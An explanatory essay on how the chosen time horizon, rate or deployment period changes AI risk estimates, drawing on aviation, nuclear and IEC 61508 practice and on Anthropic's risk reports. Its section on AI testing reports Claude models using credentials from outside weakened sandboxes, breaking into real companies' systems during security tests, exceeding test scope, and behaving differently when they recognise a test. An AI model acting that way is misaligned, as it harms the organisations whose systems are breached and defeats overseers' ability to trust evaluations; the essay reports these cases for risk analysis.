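# How the choice of time horizon changes conclusions in AI risk assessments

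## What the period covered does to a probability of failure

The horizon of a risk estimate is the length of time, or the number of uses, over which an assessor totals the chance of failure. Any system that runs more than once has a different probability of failure for each horizon, and these probabilities can differ by orders of magnitude. Engineers dealt with this long before AI. For example, a pump that almost never fails on a given day may well fail during the life of the plant. The horizon matters even more for AI systems because they run so often. A language model, or an agent built on one (a system that carries out tasks by, for example, running code or sending messages), can handle millions of requests a day. At that volume, a failure far too rare to appear in testing may become likely within a few years.

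Suppose an AI agent does one million tasks a day, and each task has a one in ten billion chance of causing a disaster. Its developer has set a 1% acceptance limit (the highest probability or rate of failure that a decision-maker will allow). The chance of at least one disaster is 0.01% in a day, 0.9% in 90 days, 3.6% in a year and 31% in ten years. The agent meets the limit over 90 days but exceeds it from day 101, although the agent has not changed. A 1% limit therefore needs a stated time horizon to determine whether the agent is acceptable.

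Older industries set their limits per unit of time for this reason. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Developers of the most advanced AI more often use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, which include neither a probability nor a period. Some proposals include both. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the example of a rule that each company must incur less than 1% existential risk per month. A company exactly at that limit would accumulate a risk of about 11% over one year and 70% over ten.

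### From one task to many

Write p for the chance that one task ends in disaster and n for the number of tasks within the horizon. A single task passes without disaster with probability 1 − p. If tasks fail independently of one another, which they do not when one flaw lies behind many failures, then all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The cumulative probability, meaning the chance of at least one failure within the horizon, is whatever remains:

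P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A simpler form works when p is small. The natural logarithm of 1 − p equals −p − p²/2 and so on, and for tiny p only the first term matters. Hence (1 − p)^n is very nearly exp(−np), and

P ≈ 1 − exp(−np)

For the agent, np is 0.0001 per day, so the probability of failure over d days is approximately 1 − exp(−0.0001d). This formula reproduces all four figures above. Even over ten years, the exact and approximate answers differ by only about one part in a hundred billion.

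The gap between the methods becomes visible when p is larger. Adams's 2017 NASA note, *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, uses the example of a "100-year" floodplain, where the chance of a flood is 1 in 100 each year. Over ten years, treating each year as a separate trial gives a 9.6% chance of at least one flood, and the exponential formula gives 9.5%. Adding the yearly probabilities would give 10%. Addition never gives less than the exact answer, so it is a safe shortcut while the total is small, but over 200 years it would give a 200% chance of a flood instead of the correct 87%.

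Some tasks are more dangerous than others, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. The probability of at least one failure is one minus the product of the chances that each query passes safely. When the individual probabilities are small, the result depends almost entirely on their sum. The agent's daily total of 0.0001 could come from a million equally risky tasks, or from 999,999 harmless ones and a single task with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster. The risk over any horizon is the same in both cases, but a tester who tried a thousand ordinary tasks would probably miss the dangerous one.

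### When the hazard changes

So far we have assumed that the risk per task is fixed. When it varies, reliability engineers use the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of time or use, given no failure so far. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, compares this rate to a speedometer reading, which applies to one instant and may be different the next.

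The step from hazard to probability takes a few lines. Let h(t) be the hazard rate and S(t) the chance of having survived to time t. To survive a further moment dt, a system must first reach t and then not fail, so S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)dt). It follows that the logarithm of S falls at the rate h(t). Adding up that fall from the start to the end of the horizon, T, gives

P(T) = 1 − exp(−H(T)), where H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

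H is the cumulative hazard. If the hazard is constant, H is the rate times the time, so the formula reduces to the earlier one. The hazard at every moment determines the whole distribution of failure times, as IEEE's *Hazard Function* points out, but its value at a single moment does not.

In a worked example from NIST, car fuel pumps wear out, so their hazard rises with use. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% fail within five years. The same formula puts first-year failures at only 3.1%, and multiplying that by five would give about 16%, roughly half the correct figure. Many products also have a high hazard at first. It falls as faulty units drop out, stays flat for most of the useful life and rises again at the end, a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve.

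When a hazard changes over time, the choice of horizon can also change which of two systems is safer. The agent above has a constant hazard of 0.0001 a day. Suppose a second agent has a hazard of 0.0004 a day for the first 30 days, until its developer has fixed the early faults, and 0.00001 a day after that. Over 90 days the first agent is safer, with a 0.9% probability of failure against 1.25%. Over a year the second is safer, at 1.5% against 3.6%, and the totals cross at 130 days. An assessor with a 90-day horizon and a 1% limit would approve the first agent and reject the second, although the first is more than twice as likely to fail over the year.

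In some recent models of catastrophic risk from AI, the probability of failure depends strongly on when the period covered ends. The AI Futures Project describes a takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its worked example puts the chance of an irreversible loss of human control during an unslowed takeoff at 75%, which is a judgement. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. The calibration in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) places three quarters of this hazard in the last three months. An assessment that stopped three months before the end of the takeoff would therefore give a probability of 29%. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff is complete, so the 75% also covers only the period up to a chosen end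 date.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger one. State hazard builds up over time, while step hazard depends on how far capability advances, regardless of speed. Suppose a development programme carries a total step hazard of 0.18 and a state hazard of 0.01 a month. Over 18 months, the average hazard is 0.02 a month and the cumulative probability of failure is 30%. At half the speed, the average falls to 0.015 a month, but the cumulative probability rises to 42% because the state hazard has twice as long to build up. A monthly limit on hazard can therefore favour the slower programme even though it is more likely to end in failure. Extra time lowers the total risk only if it allows enough safety research to reduce the later hazard,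 and Gan says nobody knows how productive that research would be.

### Rate, expected count and the chance of at least one

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. The rate is the number of failures per task, per day or per year. The expected count is the average number of failures over a horizon, which for a constant rate is the rate multiplied by the horizon. The probability of at least one failure is the cumulative probability derived above. Adams warns that a failure probability is not a failure rate. The running example shows how the count and the probability move as the horizon grows:

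| Horizon | Tasks | Expected number of disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 90 days | 90 million | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| One year | 365 million | 0.0365 | 3.6% |
| Ten years | 3.65 billion | 0.365 | 31% |
| A hundred years | 36.5 billion | 3.65 | 97% |

When the expected count of failures is below about 0.1, it exceeds the probability of at least one failure by no more than about a twentieth, so the two are interchangeable for most purposes. At an expected count of 1, the probability is 63%. The gap keeps widening beyond that because the count keeps growing, while the probability cannot exceed 100%.

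Whether to use a rate or a probability depends on what happens after a failure. NIST explains that, strictly, a hazard rate applies only to first failures, in items that leave service when they fail. For a repairable system, which returns to service after each failure, engineers count the failures and track how fast the average count rises. An agent that leaks a customer's file and is back in use the next morning is a repairable system in this sense. For a disaster that nobody can undo, only the first occurrence matters, so the probability is the natural measure.

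The probability of at least one failure is nearly useless for assessing frequent, lesser harms. Suppose two chatbots each answer a million questions a day, and one gives a harmful answer to one question in every 100,000 while the other does so for one in every 10,000. Both are practically certain to give a harmful answer on any given day, but the first gives ten on average and the second a hundred. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the expected number of failures instead. The method gives a model the same prompts many times, estimates the chance of failure per response, and multiplies it by the number of queries expected in service. In one comparison, each model produced 9,000 responses to 90 prompts. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in their predicted number of failures.

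A rate also needs a unit, and the choice of unit can change the result. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) glossary defines exposure time as the time during which the events in question can occur, and requires its units to be specified, because a year of reactor operation is not the same as a calendar year at the site. If the agent's traffic doubles, its rate per day doubles while its rate per task stays the same, and it now crosses the 1% limit on day 51.

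### Episodes, deployments and longer horizons

An episode is one self-contained run of a system, such as a task, a conversation, or a trip in a self-driving car. A deployment is the entire use of one system, from release to withdrawal or replacement. A cumulative horizon can be longer still, covering every copy of the system and the versions that replace it. Suppose the developer replaces its agent every 90 days with an equally risky one. Each deployment meets the 1% limit, with a 0.9% chance of disaster, but the chance of disaster over four consecutive deployments is 3.5%.

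"Time horizon" has another, largely unrelated meaning in AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the term in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyses this measure as a way to express AI capability in interpretable units. The measure describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run on its own. METR notes that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. For a risk assessor, each of those problems is another chance to fail.

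People also use "horizon" for the date by which a forecast should come true. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) looks back on a median guess that the leading 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. This prediction involves both of these other senses, since the 24 hours measure a task and the end of 2026 is the deadline for scoring the guess. Neither is a period over which a risk has been added up.

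### Three views and what divides them

Some assessors judge the rate, and require the chance of failure per use, per hour or per year to stay below a limit, however long the system is in service. Others judge the deployment. They add up the chance of failure over one released system or one reporting period, and decide again when the next begins. A third group adds up the risk over the whole life of a system, its copies and its successors, and applies the limit to the sum. The agent in the running example could pass a per-task limit, pass as a 90-day deployment and fail over ten years, even if all the assessors agreed on the numbers.

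The formulas above treat the one in ten billion as an independent chance of failure on each task, so risk accumulates over time. If the figure instead reflects doubt about whether the agent is safe at all, a long run without failure is evidence that it is safe, and later years should add less to the estimated risk. Jones and colleagues observe that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while systems in service handle billions a day, so the evidence may not support a claim about a long horizon even where that horizon is the one that matters. A short assessment can also miss delayed harm. If it covers 90 days and counts only visible failures, it will miss damage done on day 10 that surfaces on day 200.

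The rule Lifland and colleagues suggest applies to each company separately, so it doesn't account for the combined risk to people exposed to several companies. If four companies each ran a 1% risk each month for a year, and their risks were independent, people exposed to all four would face a combined risk of 38%.

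## The case for judging by the rate per use, per hour or per year

A failure rate describes a system, while a total also depends on how much people use it and for how long. The agent in the running example is no more dangerous per task in its tenth year than on its first day. It crosses the 1% limit on day 101 only because the assessment adds up the risk over time. Neither a developer who shortens the assessment nor a regulator who lengthens it can change the rate.

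Rates also allow a fair comparison between systems with different amounts of use. Suppose a rival agent does only 10,000 tasks a day but has a one in a billion chance of disaster on each. Its chance of a disaster within a year is 0.36%, a tenth of the first agent's 3.6%, although each of its tasks is ten times as dangerous. A customer who compared the yearly figures would pick the rival. If every customer did so, and the rival took over the first agent's million tasks a day, the chance of a disaster within a year would rise to 31%.

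The person exposed to a risk often cares about the rate too. A passenger on a two-hour flight faces two hours of danger, whether ten aircraft of that type are in service or a thousand. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that accident statistics are reported per flight, per departure and per flight-hour, and considers exposure time the most relevant to people's lives.

Operators can monitor a rate while the system runs, but nobody can observe a ten-year total until ten years have passed. The safer chatbot in the earlier example gives about ten harmful answers a day. If that rate stayed the same, a day with 20 or more would happen by chance only about once in 300 days, so operators would soon notice if it doubled. Monitoring works much less well for disasters. The agent would average one every 27 years, so its operator could only watch for lesser failures that might precede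 one.

A rate has no end date, but the choice of unit can change which system looks safer. Suppose a long-haul airline has one accident per five million eight-hour flights, and a short-haul airline has one per ten million one-hour flights. The short-haul airline is twice as safe per flight, but the long-haul airline is four times as safe per hour. The flight is the better unit if most of the danger lies in take-off and landing, and the hour is better if the danger builds up with time in the air.

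### Failures per demand and failures per hour

IEC 61508, a widely used standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, has two units and a rule for choosing between them. It covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. Each safety function, such as shutting a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high, is assigned one of four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the most demanding.

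The unit depends on how often the function has to act. If it has to act once a year or less, the standard uses the average probability that the function fails when called on. If it has to act more often or continuously, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour. The frequency is based on how often the function is needed, even if the device that performs it runs all the time. A car's airbag computer, for example, runs whenever the car does, but the car rarely needs the airbag.

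| Safety integrity level | Low demand: average probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The numbers are only part of the test, since a device must also meet requirements on design quality and redundancy.

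Having two measures is useful in practice because the better one depends on how often a safety device is needed. A shutdown valve can stick without anyone noticing, and a stuck valve does no harm until the pressure rises. If the pressure rises only once in several years, a routine test will often find the fault first, so the better measure is the probability that the valve is stuck when the pressure rises. If the pressure rises every day, it will almost always rise again before the next test. Nearly every dangerous fault then leads to an accident, so the rate of faults is the better measure.

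Consider a device that has 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous failures per hour, or about one per century. Technicians test it once a year and repair any fault they find. Write λ for the failure rate and T for the time between tests. Just after a test, the chance that the device has a hidden fault is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line and reaches about λT just before the next test. A demand that arrives at a random moment therefore meets a faulty device with an average probability of

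λT/2 = (1.14 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760)/2 ≈ 0.005

That puts the device at level 2, but the hourly measure puts it at level 1, because 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ is just above the level 2 ceiling of 10⁻⁶. The two columns of the table nearly agree at one demand a year, since a year has close to 10,000 hours, but the per-demand measure averages over the time between tests, which halves the figure. Any device of this kind with a yearly test and an hourly failure rate between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ gets level 2 by the per-demand measure and level 1 by the hourly one. If demands on the device rise from one a year to two, the hourly measure applies under the standard, and the unchanged device drops to level 1.

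The test schedule also affects the average probability of failure per demand, but not the hourly failure rate, which stays at 1.14 × 10⁻⁶. If technicians test the device every four years, the average rises to 0.02, and the device falls to level 1 on this measure too. If they test it every ten weeks, the average drops just below 0.001, which meets level 3.

So the per-demand measure includes a period, the time a fault can stay hidden. A defender of rates can accept this because the period comes from the maintenance schedule, and an assessor cannot change it without changing how the plant operates.

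AI safeguards raise the same question of which column applies. A filter that blocks requests for help building a weapon may receive such a request less than once a year from any one customer, but many times a day from all customers together. Across the whole service it is a high-demand function, and a yearly test would come far too late to limit the damage from a hidden fault.

### Aviation's limit of one in a billion

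Regulators derived aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour from an accident record and defined it by the life of a fleet, although it looks like a pure rate. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's current guidance, traces the number to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly 10% of these, and concluded that such faults should cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours.

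That target covered all system faults together, and the regulators found it impractical to analyse every hazard and prove that the sum was low enough. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, meaning combinations of faults and circumstances that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Each condition received an equal share:

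10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 0.1 from system faults ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

All three inputs are round numbers. An aircraft with 200 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would pass every individual check but have twice the intended accident rate. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable safety record, and it says the values are not goals or expectations for accident rates.

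The FAA calls a failure condition that meets this limit "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. The less strict categories also refer to lifetimes. A "probable" condition, at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ per hour, is expected to occur at least once in the life of each aircraft. An "extremely remote" one, at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, may occur a few times in the life of the whole fleet. Even the hourly average is defined over a lifetime, as the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total operating hours. In practice, engineers usually calculate it from a single flight of average length.

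A catastrophic failure condition with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour fits the description "not expected to occur" only if the fleet is small enough. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in all, the expected count over the life of the fleet is 0.06, and the description is reasonable. With ten times as many aircraft, the expected count is 0.6 and the chance of at least one occurrence is 45%, so the description is no longer fair, even though the hourly rate is the same. Even in the smaller fleet, a hundred such conditions would together cause about six catastrophes.

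Which aircraft count as the fleet is partly a matter of convenience. According to the FAA, the aim was a probability so low that nobody expects the failure on any transport aircraft covered by the rule. But the agency approves one aircraft type at a time, so it asks manufacturers to show this only for their own type.

Much of this is compatible with judging by the rate. A regulator makes the lifetime judgement once, when setting the limit, and engineers can then work with an hourly figure for decades. This works only if use stays near the level the regulator assumed. Aircraft production is slow and fairly predictable, whereas the use of an AI system can grow very quickly. The agent in the running example does 60 million tasks in 60 days, which equals the number of hours the fleet above flies in its whole life. The agent's chance of disaster per task is a tenth of what aviation allows per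 hour for one failure condition, yet its total chance of disaster exceeds a 1% limit within four months.

Aviation does not rely on the rate alone either. A manufacturer that meets the 10⁻⁹ figure can still fail certification if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A single fault must not be able to cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how unlikely the fault is. The rules also limit how long a fault may stay hidden. One accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below 1 in 1,000. If a catastrophe requires both a hidden fault with that probability and a second failure, the second failure may occur at up to about 10⁻⁶ per hour, which gives a combined rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. As with the shutdown valve, the hourly rate holds only if someone does the checks on time.

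### Failure rates in AI testing

AI developers also report rates, usually as the share of test scenarios in which a model does something it should not. Anthropic tested whether several of its Claude models would reach beyond a sandbox that the testers had deliberately weakened. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that should keep a model away from everything outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5.

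Such a rate is good for comparing models under the same conditions. Mythos 5 crossed the boundary more than twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2, a gap wide enough to establish with a few dozen scenarios. The two newer models, at 3.1% and 3.3%, are best treated as equal on this test. To detect a true gap of that size four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 120,000 independent scenarios for each model.

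A comparison can also mislead if models behave differently when they treat a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of the models' internal states during automated audits. The analysis linked signs of treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice or action in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much, or in which direction, this changes the models' behaviour.

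The effect could matter for close comparisons. If the same percentages applied to the sandbox test, and neither model ever crossed the boundary when it recognised a test, the rates in the remaining scenarios would be 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 5.2% for Opus 5.5, which reverses their order. Both assumptions are extreme, and a correction of this size would not remove the gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models.

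None of the three percentages is the risk of deploying a model. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of real tasks that fall into different situations, and r₁, r₂ and so on the model's failure rates in them. The failure rate in use is then

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

The sandbox test estimates one of the r values and none of the w values. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 tasks, customers of Mythos 5.2 put it in a badly secured environment like the one in the test. That alone would produce 31 boundary crossings per million tasks. If customers of Mythos 5 did so in only one of every 100,000 tasks, the result would be 3.9 per million. Mythos 5.2, which did far better in the test, would then cross boundaries about eight times as often in use. Estimating the total harm from a deployment would also require the number of tasks and the harm a typical crossing does.

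An incident rate depends heavily on what is counted in the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns Claude models that gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After discovering a fourth in transcripts the scan had missed, it searched 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe, a rate of one in 120 million. The rate was one in 2.3 million among the 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access.

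All three figures are correct, though they differ by a factor of up to 2,500 for nearly the same set of events. The lowest figure is mainly due to including hundreds of millions of runs that show no sign of a connection to the outside world. None of the figures covers use by customers.

A single difficult scenario can give a far higher rate than ordinary use. In a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards of the generally released models were off. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 took one kind of unwanted action, aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These percentages count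 different behaviour in different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. The 21% is useful for studying what a model does under those test conditions, while the 0.01% is closer to what an operator would want to monitor from week to week.

Aviation partly solves the problem of mix. The FAA publishes accepted probabilities for many of the conditions an aircraft may meet. Engineers should usually assume a probability of 1 for conditions the aircraft is specifically designed to handle, such as landing in very poor visibility. General-purpose AI has no comparable list of conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, because what these systems can do depends on prompts, tools and the other software around them. It also finds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Assuming a probability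 of 1 would not help much either, because it would treat every task as if it took place in a weakened sandbox. At a million tasks a day, the predicted number of boundary crossings for Mythos 5.2 would be 31,000 a day.

Developers therefore use judgement to turn test rates into a risk rating. Anthropic rates the risk from misaligned behaviour by Mythos 5.2 as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but says such assessments ultimately come down to "vibes". In his account, the company gathers data, the numbers go up, and the company decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold.

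## The case for judging one deployment or reporting period at a time

On the second of the three views, the acceptance limit applies to the risk added by a single decision, such as whether a space agency launches a particular flight or an AI developer releases a particular model. That risk is counted only over the time for which the decision-maker knows the conditions. Risk from the next flight or model is counted when the decision-maker decides on that one.

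NASA's crew-safety limit for commercial flights to the International Space Station applies to a whole mission. The chance of losing the crew must be no more than 1 in 270, or 0.37%, over 210 days. A daily limit would fit worse because launch and return happen once, however long the crew stays. Suppose half of the 0.37% comes from launch and return, and the rest builds up evenly in orbit. A ten-day mission in the same spacecraft would have a risk of 0.19%, about half that of the long mission, but its risk per day would be 11 times as high.

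The limit still has to specify a mission length. On the same assumption, a spacecraft that only just met the limit for a 210-day stay would fail it for a 420-day stay, which would carry a risk of 0.56%. The limit also doesn't cap the risk of the whole programme. Twenty missions, each exactly at 1 in 270, have about a 7% chance of losing at least one crew. Those who favour judging each mission separately can reply that NASA can stop after any mission, so it never has to commit to twenty.

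Being able to reconsider a deployment can greatly lower its risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI agent has a hidden flaw that would give it a disaster hazard of 0.002 a day, and that its risk is negligible without the flaw. If it runs unchecked for a year, the chance of a disaster is 5.2%. Now suppose the developer reviews the agent on day 90, has an 80% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, and withdraws the agent on finding it. The chance of a disaster over the year falls to 2.4%, so an assessor who ignored the review would estimate more than twice the true risk. This reduction depends entirely on how well the review detects the flaw. If nobody could detect it until it caused a disaster, the chance would stay at 5.2%.

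Developers sometimes decide against a release. In August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model it calls Model 2, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both decisions held back models that were not yet public. Withdrawing a model that customers already rely on is harder, but the argument that developers can decide again later depends on that being a real possibility too.

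The other reason to judge a limited period is that evidence about one model may not apply to the next, and a ten-year argument would have to cover models that nobody has designed yet. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) built its safety argument around Claude Opus 4 and listed the conditions under which the argument would also cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The company left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's use after release to keep the argument transferable.

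### How often Anthropic reports, and on what

The most detailed reporting schedule is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. A report may include later information, but Anthropic does not promise that it will be complete.

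A report covers every model available to the public on the coverage date. It also covers internal models if Anthropic has determined that their risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Covering internal models is sensible because the company's most capable model may never be released.

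Anthropic must analyse a single model between regular reports if it publicly releases one significantly more capable than all those whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must also do so if it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, and must then publish the analysis within 30 days. The next regular report must also consider whether decisions to use such internal models still seem reasonable.

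This schedule sets how often Anthropic reports, but not the period over which the company adds up the risk. The agent in the running example has a 0.9% chance of disaster over 90 days and 1.8% over 180. If its developer totalled the risk up to the next report, the agent would meet a 1% limit on a three-month schedule and exceed it on a six-month one, both of which the policy allows. If the developer instead totalled the risk over two years of expected service, the total would be 7%, however often it reported.

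Anthropic chose the intervals largely for practical reasons. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between its model evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains that one round had finished three days late and that the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The coverage date, new in version 3.4 of the policy, means that authors don't have to add very recent changes at short notice. These are good reasons for a reporting interval, but they have little to do with how fast the risk builds up.

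Under this schedule, if conditions change the day after a coverage date, about seven months may pass before a regular report describes the change, because the current report can take up to 30 days to appear and the next one comes six months later. Off-cycle analyses shorten this delay for more dangerous models, but not for a safeguard that stops working, because Anthropic generally leaves changes in safeguards to the next regular report.

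An assessment can also fail to account for a safeguard being off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. During that time, in its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Conditions are easier to know over a short period, but someone still has to check them.

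### Absolute and marginal risk

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's activities as a whole and considers two kinds of risk for each threat. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

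Over the same six months, a model's marginal risk can be low while its absolute risk is high. If several rivals offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a would-be attacker whom Anthropic turns away can use one of those instead, so Anthropic's model adds little risk. The policy allows the company to proceed partly because marginal risk is low, but requires it to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

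Marginal risk also makes the period harder to choose, because it depends on what competitors do. A developer may know its own plans for the next six months but can only guess at its competitors' plans. If a rival improved its safeguards, Anthropic's marginal risk would rise even if Anthropic's models stayed the same.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible". In an April update on a single model, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and rated the risk "low".

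Higher uncertainty explains much of the last increase in the rating. In a later system card, the technical document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic attributes the rating to uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (the pen name of Mowshowitz) reports that the company's individual claims would support "very low", but it chose "low" out of caution. Being less sure of an estimate is a good reason to raise a rating even if the models have not changed, so the rise doesn't show that a disaster had become more likely per day of use.

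The models had changed too. The February analysis concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, while the August one covered Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic had also revised its policy four times since February, rewriting its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Because the models, the evidence and parts of the policy all differed, the two periods' ratings are not directly comparable.

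Even the August report included evidence from after its coverage date of 15 July. It was published on 14 August, exactly at the end of the 30 days that the policy allows. On 30 July, Anthropic first disclosed break-ins by its own models during security tests. A strict cut-off would have left this disclosure for the next report, so it is fortunate that the policy allows reports to include later information.

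Both ratings are given in words, without a percentage or an expiry date. Anthropic had said the reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but "low" could mean a 0.1% chance in a year or a 2% chance over a model's whole life. The February report does give a figure for the size of the harm. Sabotage is a priority if it could make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by raising the probability by half or more. The report doesn't specify the starting probability or the period, so an increase of half could mean going from 2% to 3% or from 20% to 30%.

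In August Anthropic defined the risk more formally as the total expected catastrophic harm, after safeguards, from misaligned computations by the covered models. Roughly, a computation is misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for the model. Expected harm differs from the probability of at least one disaster because it multiplies the chance of each outcome by its severity, so a 1% chance of a thousand deaths counts the same as a 10% chance of a hundred.

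The definition adds up harm over computations and has no end date. Taken literally, it would cover the whole deployment of Mythos 5 and Model 2, until the last copy stops running. Yet Anthropic replaces the rating every three to six months, as if it applied only until the next report. The two readings give similar totals for a model that will soon retire, but counting the whole deployment could give a far larger total if the model stays in service for years.

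The assessment leaves out risks from future models, except where a current model's misalignment could pass to its successors. As thezvi points out, this means it doesn't project where the risk is heading. He accepts the omission in a 186-page report, but would like later editions to estimate the risk from future models and describe what developers need to do about it. Someone who favors judging one deployment at a time can answer that each future model will get its own assessment, which is fair as long as that assessment comes before the model is heavily used.

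Outside review also takes time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. On a three-month schedule, the next report would have been due less than four weeks later. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

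### Other developers and the law

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI judges whether a model reaches a High or Critical level of capability in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gives no probability or period for it. It carries out new assessments in response to events, such as a new frontier model or a significant change in how it deploys one.

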